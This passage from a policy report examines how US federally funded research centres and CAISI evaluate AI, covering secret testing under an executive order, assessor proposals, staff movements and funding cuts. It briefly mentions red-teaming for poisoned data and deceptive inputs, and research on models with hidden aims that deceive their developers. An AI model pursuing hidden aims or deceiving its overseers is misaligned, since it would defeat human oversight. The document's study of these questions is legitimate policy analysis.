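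#### Evaluations that stay secret

CAISI's findings could be useful to alignment researchers if the center published them. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why the reports had stopped. Two anonymous former officials said the center's staff had recently begun to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead the center to soften its findings to suit the technology industry. Others think it could bring the center more influence and money.

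The center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. With so little money, it would have good reason to borrow experts from the federally funded research centers, if their sponsors could spare them.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It moves an important part of model testing further from public view. The order gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified way of measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks and cyberdefense. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order bars the use of these provisions to create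 a mandatory license.

The order doesn't mention any FFRDC or UARC. The agencies that carry it out can use one, and the NSA has its own FFRDC at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so a center may well be involved without public disclosure. The order also allows agencies to share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to the agencies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the White House had finalized the voluntary framework in August but still hadn't published it.

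Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a public benchmark would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. But she objects that the order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress and gives the government's auditors no role. Academic researchers won't know where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently.

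The benchmark has a further limitation for alignment researchers, which publication wouldn't fix. It measures whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, not whether it would do so against its operators' wishes. A model that scores high could still be perfectly obedient.

Civilian evaluators also lack good ways to test agents. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. A test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake the agent made while booking it. The centers have published little that would fill this gap.

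#### MITRE's centers at NIST

MITRE has the clearest formal link with NIST. It already ran NIST's National Cybersecurity FFRDC, and on December 22, MITRE (2025) announced that NIST had chosen it to operate two new AI centers. One center aims to make American manufacturing more productive. The other aims to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks by detecting threats as they happen, automating the response and predicting failures.

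Both centers will draw on ATLAS, Caldera (MITRE's attack simulator) and MITRE's AI laboratory. This is a documented route by which work that began partly for defense sponsors could reach factories and power companies. The route does not extend to alignment research, because neither center is tasked with finding out whether advanced models have hidden aims. MITRE's announcement describes plans and reports no results. Mark Peters, MITRE's chief executive, promises "transformational research" in it, but MITRE gains work and influence from the arrangement.

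#### Should the centers check frontier models?

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants to give the centers a much larger role. Its proposal, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 9, 2026), points out that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The proposal would have the Defense Department appoint FFRDCs as outside assessors. It names MITRE's defense center, Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

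The centers' advantages for this work include secure buildings, technical staff and existing contracts with the department. The proposal also argues that they have no stake in the result, because their agreements restrict outside work and they don't depend on money from AI developers. That is an advantage over a private firm that developers hire and can dismiss.

This is somewhat less true of MITRE than of the others, because Microsoft has worked with MITRE on ATLAS and is also one of the developers that agreed to CAISI testing in May. MITRE's defense center may have no part in that relationship, but it should at least disclose the relationship if it assesses Microsoft's models.

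Another difficulty is that sponsors already want more staff time from the defense FFRDCs than Congress allows. The proposal concedes that an extra assessor would take time and money but calls this manageable. Developers would give the government at most 30 days with a model before trusted partners got it. That might be enough time to repeat an automated test but not to study a model's internal activity in depth.

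*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a second proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that no federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth that the Commerce Department needs for its work on AI. It proposes a new FFRDC, sponsored by Commerce, that would do research, develop standards and look for security risks in AI. One clear advantage for alignment research is that Commerce would have less reason than the NSA to classify the laboratory's findings. Publication would still depend on Commerce, which also houses CAISI.

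The proposal to use existing centers has a more basic weakness, because it equates independence from developers with independence in general. Under the executive order, the person whose judgment needs checking is the director of the NSA. The NSA sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing, so that center would be reviewing its own sponsor. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering sponsors the other three centers and is outside the NSA, but both are part of the Defense Department.

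## Do staff move from the centers into alignment research?

Staff leave the centers for AI companies, government offices and policy institutes, but nobody seems to have published a count of those who go into alignment research. Official biographies document a few careers, mostly of senior people, and none includes a clear move into the field. Mikel Rodriguez came closest when he left MITRE to work on AI security at Google DeepMind, but he then returned to MITRE.

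### Where people went

The table lists seven people whose careers include a center or one of its sponsors.

| Person | Center | Other employers | Kind of destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mikel Rodriguez | MITRE, twice | Google DeepMind | Frontier laboratory |
| Diane Staheli | Lincoln Laboratory, twice | The Pentagon's AI office, the White House, NIST | Government |
| William Streilein | Lincoln Laboratory, twice | The Pentagon's AI office, Noblis | Government, then a nonprofit |
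| Chris Fall | MITRE | Commerce Department, including CAISI | Government |
| Andrew Lohn | Sandia, then RAND | Georgetown University, the White House | University policy institute |
| Jason Matheny | APL | IARPA, Georgetown University, the White House, RAND | Government, then a nonprofit |
| Jeff Alstott | None before RAND | IARPA, the White House, RAND | Government, then a nonprofit |

Rodriguez did similar work at MITRE and Google DeepMind. At MITRE he built and led an AI red team for the Defense Department, according to Black Hat's *Mikel Rodriguez*. The team focused on deployed systems that might be vulnerable to poisoned training data, deceptive inputs or copying. At Google DeepMind he led a team that attacked and defended the company's models. He also led tests of how well its Gemini models could carry out cyberattacks, according to *Mikel Rodriguez PhD*, a speaker biography from Oak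 Ridge National Laboratory.

A frontier laboratory evidently found his knowledge useful, but his job was mainly to measure models' capabilities and protect them from attackers, not to look for unintended aims. A red team may still come across such aims, so he could count as an alignment researcher under a broad definition.

Diane Staheli is the clearest example of an AI assurance specialist who moved into government. She led a Lincoln Laboratory group on the subject, according to DARPA's *Ms. Diane Staheli*. CDAO (2022) announced in June that she would run its Responsible AI Division, which was later short of staff. USCC's *Diane Staheli* (2026), a biography for a commission that advises Congress on China, also lists posts at the White House and a visiting fellowship at NIST. The fellowship is a personal link between the laboratory and NIST, which houses the main civilian evaluator, but the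 biography doesn't say what she worked on there. By April 2026 she was back at Lincoln Laboratory.

William Streilein became the Pentagon AI office's first chief technology officer. He had earlier worked in biotechnology at Lincoln Laboratory, promoting the use of AI in that field, according to CDAO's *Dr. William (Bill) Streilein*. He rejoined the laboratory in 2024 and later left for Noblis, a nonprofit science and technology organization, according to GovCon Wire's *William Streilein Joins Noblis as CTO*.

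Among former center staff, Chris Fall reached the most senior position in civilian AI evaluation. He spent three years as MITRE's vice president of applied sciences, became an adviser at the Commerce Department and took over CAISI in April 2026. He resigned three months later (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and an official said the appointment had been interim from the start. Fall had also run the Energy Department's Office of Science, so his government career may have helped him get the job more than his time at MITRE did. There is no sign that he worked on AI assurance at MITRE.

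Lohn's career shows why a list of employers can mislead. According to *Andrew Lohn*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), he worked on materials science and nanotechnology at Sandia and led research on AI and cybersecurity only later, at RAND. He then joined CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University. A list of his employers would suggest a move from a nuclear weapons laboratory into AI policy, but he took no AI testing methods with him from Sandia.

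Matheny worked at APL before joining IARPA, according to CNAS's *Dr. Jason Matheny*. He later directed IARPA, founded CSET, led White House policy on technology and national security, and became RAND's president in July 2022, according to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023). Alstott managed research programs at IARPA, some of them on AI, and had moved to RAND by April 2025, according to SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025). He moved from a sponsor to an organization that runs FFRDCs.

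Four of the seven served on the National Security Council staff, which coordinates security policy for the president. Only one went to a frontier laboratory. Government may be the usual destination, or people with government posts may just be more likely to have public biographies.

### Why seven careers give no rate

The seven are easy to find because they became prominent. MITRE (2025) issued a press release about Rodriguez when he returned. A younger researcher who left for Anthropic and stayed there might never appear in a center's announcements. A search of official biographies therefore probably overrepresents senior people and those who came back.

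A rate needs a denominator, which is the number of people who could have moved and how long someone watched them:

yearly rate = number of moves ÷ (number of people × years observed)

If two people in a group of 25 moved into alignment research over four years, the rate would be 2 moves per 100 person-years, or 2 percent a year. If the same two moves came from a group of 500, the rate would be 0.1 percent. MITRE says it has hundreds of data scientists and AI engineers, but it doesn't say how many work on assurance or how many leave each year.

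The TrojAI final report by Reese and colleagues lists about 25 authors who work at the centers, and a researcher could start by looking up their later jobs. Even a complete search would leave a lot of uncertainty about other center staff. If none of the 25 had moved into alignment research, the true share among similar people could still be as high as 11 percent, by the same 95 percent calculation used for the vehicle detector. If two had moved, the plausible range would be about 1 to 26 percent.

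The TrojAI list also includes a comparison group. More than 30 of the listed authors were on the detector teams, at universities and companies, and worked on the same problem at the same time. If many more of them than of the centers' staff had gone into alignment research, that would suggest that something about the centers keeps staff from making the move. It wouldn't prove it, because people who prefer universities may already differ from people who prefer defense laboratories.

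The list in the final report, which appeared in January 2026, may also leave out people who left the program early, and a study of departures needs those people most. People who wrote the program's 2020 papers would make a better starting group.

It would also be a mistake to choose the group after seeing who moved. Lincoln Laboratory's comments on NIST's plans for managing AI risk, by Kratkiewicz and colleagues, name nine contributors. At least two of them, Staheli and Streilein, went to the Pentagon's AI office. That is at least 22 percent, but choosing this document because it names those two guarantees a high figure.

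Alignment research also needs to be defined in advance, because the definition changes the count. The seven careers include one move from a center to safety-related work at a frontier laboratory, and it counts only if the definition includes AI security.

Low turnover at the centers is compatible with a large effect on alignment research if the field is much smaller than the centers' AI staff. For example, if ten people left centers with 2,000 AI staff and joined a field of 200 alignment researchers, the centers would lose half a percent of their AI staff, which they might not notice, but those ten would make up about 5 percent of the field.

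### What holds people, and what lets them go

Moves into government may be common partly because they are easy to reverse. Lohn worked at the White House under a personnel agreement with CSET. Federal law lets agencies borrow people this way from universities, FFRDCs and some other nonprofits for a limited time, and the person usually has a job to go back to. Staheli and Streilein may have returned to Lincoln Laboratory because they were on loan, or the laboratory may have rehired them. The law doesn't cover loans to companies, so someone who wants to work at a frontier laboratory generally has to resign or negotiate leave.

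Security clearances also give researchers a reason to stay in government-related work. Normally only US citizens can get one, and only for a job that requires it. A researcher who leaves for an AI company job that doesn't require a clearance gives up one that defense employers value, and may have to wait for a new one before returning to classified work. The citizenship rule also limits movement in the other direction, because many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens. The incentive to stay could weaken if AI companies do more classified testing with the government, as CAISI's 2026 agreements allow, because the companies would then have a reason to hire people who already have clearances.

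Work at a frontier laboratory can also hurt someone's chances of holding a government post. Fall's predecessor at CAISI, Collin Burns, lost the job after the White House realized that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. This is one case, involving a political appointment at a tense time, and Rodriguez moved from Google DeepMind to MITRE with no publicly known difficulty of this kind. Still, someone at a center who hopes for a government post later might hesitate to join an AI company.

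Pay presumably attracts people to the AI companies. MITRE, MIT and Johns Hopkins University are nonprofits, so they can't offer shares, which can make early employees of a successful AI company rich. Comparing salaries alone therefore understates the difference. But pay isn't always decisive. Rodriguez returned to a nonprofit after holding a senior job at Google DeepMind.

Limits on publishing probably give researchers who want credit for their work a reason to leave a center, but also make it harder for them to get hired elsewhere. A sponsor can keep their results from the public, so they may be unable to show an employer their best work. The people who tested TrojAI's detectors are unusually well placed to move because their names are on a public report of several years' work. Frontier laboratories also keep many secrets, so a researcher whose main concern is publication might do better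 at a university.

How the centers are funded may matter more than any of this. Sponsors pay for particular tasks, and staff spend most of their time on them. A trojan specialist at Lincoln Laboratory who wants to switch to studying models that deceive their developers needs someone to pay for the hours and the laboratory's primary sponsor to approve the work. If no sponsor is interested, the researcher can do a little of it with internal funds, give up the idea or leave.

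### When a sponsor stops paying

Sponsored work can end quickly. Staff at the Institute for Defense Analyses had long analyzed weapons tests for the Pentagon's operational test office, which gives Congress and the defense secretary an independent view of whether weapons work. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered deep cuts to that office and an end to all of its contractor support within a week.

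In early June the institute received a notice "terminating all IDA tasks" for the office, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. The institute's president, Norton Schwartz, told staff that it could not sustain its current size. A spokesman confirmed that the institute would shrink but said it had not yet dismissed anyone. The number of people who eventually lost their jobs does not appear to be public.

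The institute also stored the office's test data. GAO (2026) found that the stoppage disrupted access to those data for about two months, which made it harder for the remaining officials to oversee weapons programs. Hegseth's order had allowed the office's director to ask for more money after 60 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Access evidently returned, and in June 2026 GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) raised the question of whether the department should build its own store of test data instead of relying on the institute's, so the institute was still at least storing the data.

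The office remains small. Its authorized civilian positions fell from 126 to 30, according to a critical letter from members of Congress to Hegseth, which the Office of Senator Warren (2026) released in August. War on the Rocks' estimate was a much smaller cut, of roughly half. The 2026 defense act requires the department to request enough money for the office to do its job, including contracts with FFRDCs. The letter's signers argue that the department is not doing so, but they don't say whether the institute's analytical tasks have resumed.

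An FFRDC's long-term relationship with its sponsor protects the center but not its individual teams. Because the center can't compete with companies for new work, it has to persuade another part of the government to give it work. That gives staff a reason to look for jobs elsewhere. No available account shows that the cut affected people who test AI, and the office's work covered weapons of every kind.

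Hegseth's order can't have caused MITRE's layoffs, because MITRE announced them eight weeks before the order. *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees* (JoJack, 2025) reported that MITRE notified Virginia on April 2, 2025, that it would cut 442 jobs by June 3. MITRE also had contracts with the operational test office, and by coincidence June 3 was the deadline for ending that office's contractor support.

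The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, claimed to have canceled $28.5 million in MITRE contracts. JoJack lists 11 of them, all with civilian agencies such as the tax service, the National Institutes of Health and the Social Security Administration. FFXnow's *Federal contractors in Tysons, Reston to lay off workers* puts MITRE's workforce at 9,400 and its revenue at $2.37 billion, or about $250,000 per employee. At that rate, $28.5 million would support about 113 people for a year, a quarter of the number laid off, so the publicly listed cancellations probably account for only some of the layoffs. MITRE blamed lost or canceled contracts but gave no details, so the other layoffs could have been in almost any field.

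There is no evidence that the layoffs affected MITRE's AI assurance teams, and there is some sign that AI was a priority. Eight weeks after the layoffs took effect, MITRE announced Rodriguez's return, and in December it won the two AI centers at NIST. LayoffTracker's *MITRE Corp layoffs in 2025* lists no other layoff notice from MITRE that year. Employers have to give notice only for large layoffs, so smaller cuts could have gone unrecorded.

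Laid-off staff could move into alignment research or leave AI work altogether. To find out which they did, someone would have to trace the 442 people laid off, starting with those who had worked on AI.

### RAND's other line of work

RAND runs three defense FFRDCs and also studies the dangers of advanced AI. Its Center on AI, Security, and Technology combines policy and technical research to help policymakers "prevent, prepare for, and mitigate large-scale catastrophes", according to RAND's page *James Gimbi*. Sella Nevo is the center's founding director, and RAND's *Staff* page lists separate heads for AI policy, AI security and biological risk. The center's work is closer to alignment researchers' concerns than most of what the other centers publish, though security and policy work is still fairly different from studying how a model acquires its goals.

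The limits on an FFRDC don't necessarily apply to its parent organization, so RAND can seek other money for work that no defense sponsor has ordered. MITRE could presumably do the same, so the legal form alone doesn't explain why RAND has a center on technology and security. RAND's leadership may partly explain it. Matheny came to RAND after directing IARPA and founding a policy institute for emerging technology, and Alstott, another IARPA veteran, was the center's founding director.

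If the same RAND researchers divide their time between defense tasks and AI risk, then FFRDC staff can work on AI risk without changing employers, as long as someone else pays. If RAND hired separate staff for AI risk, then RAND is evidence only that one organization can do both kinds of work. Gimbi, for instance, came from consulting on cyberattacks and a post in the Senate, not from one of RAND's defense centers. A fuller answer could come from checking the acknowledgments in RAND's publications for people who have written both a defense-funded study and a privately funded one on AI risk.

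Outside funding would free researchers from a defense sponsor's priorities, but it could create a different conflict of interest. A donor with strong views on AI regulation, or an AI company, might favor some questions over others, as the Pentagon might. RAND's judgment on AI policy would then deserve the same scrutiny as a defense center's judgment on a weapon its sponsor wants to buy.
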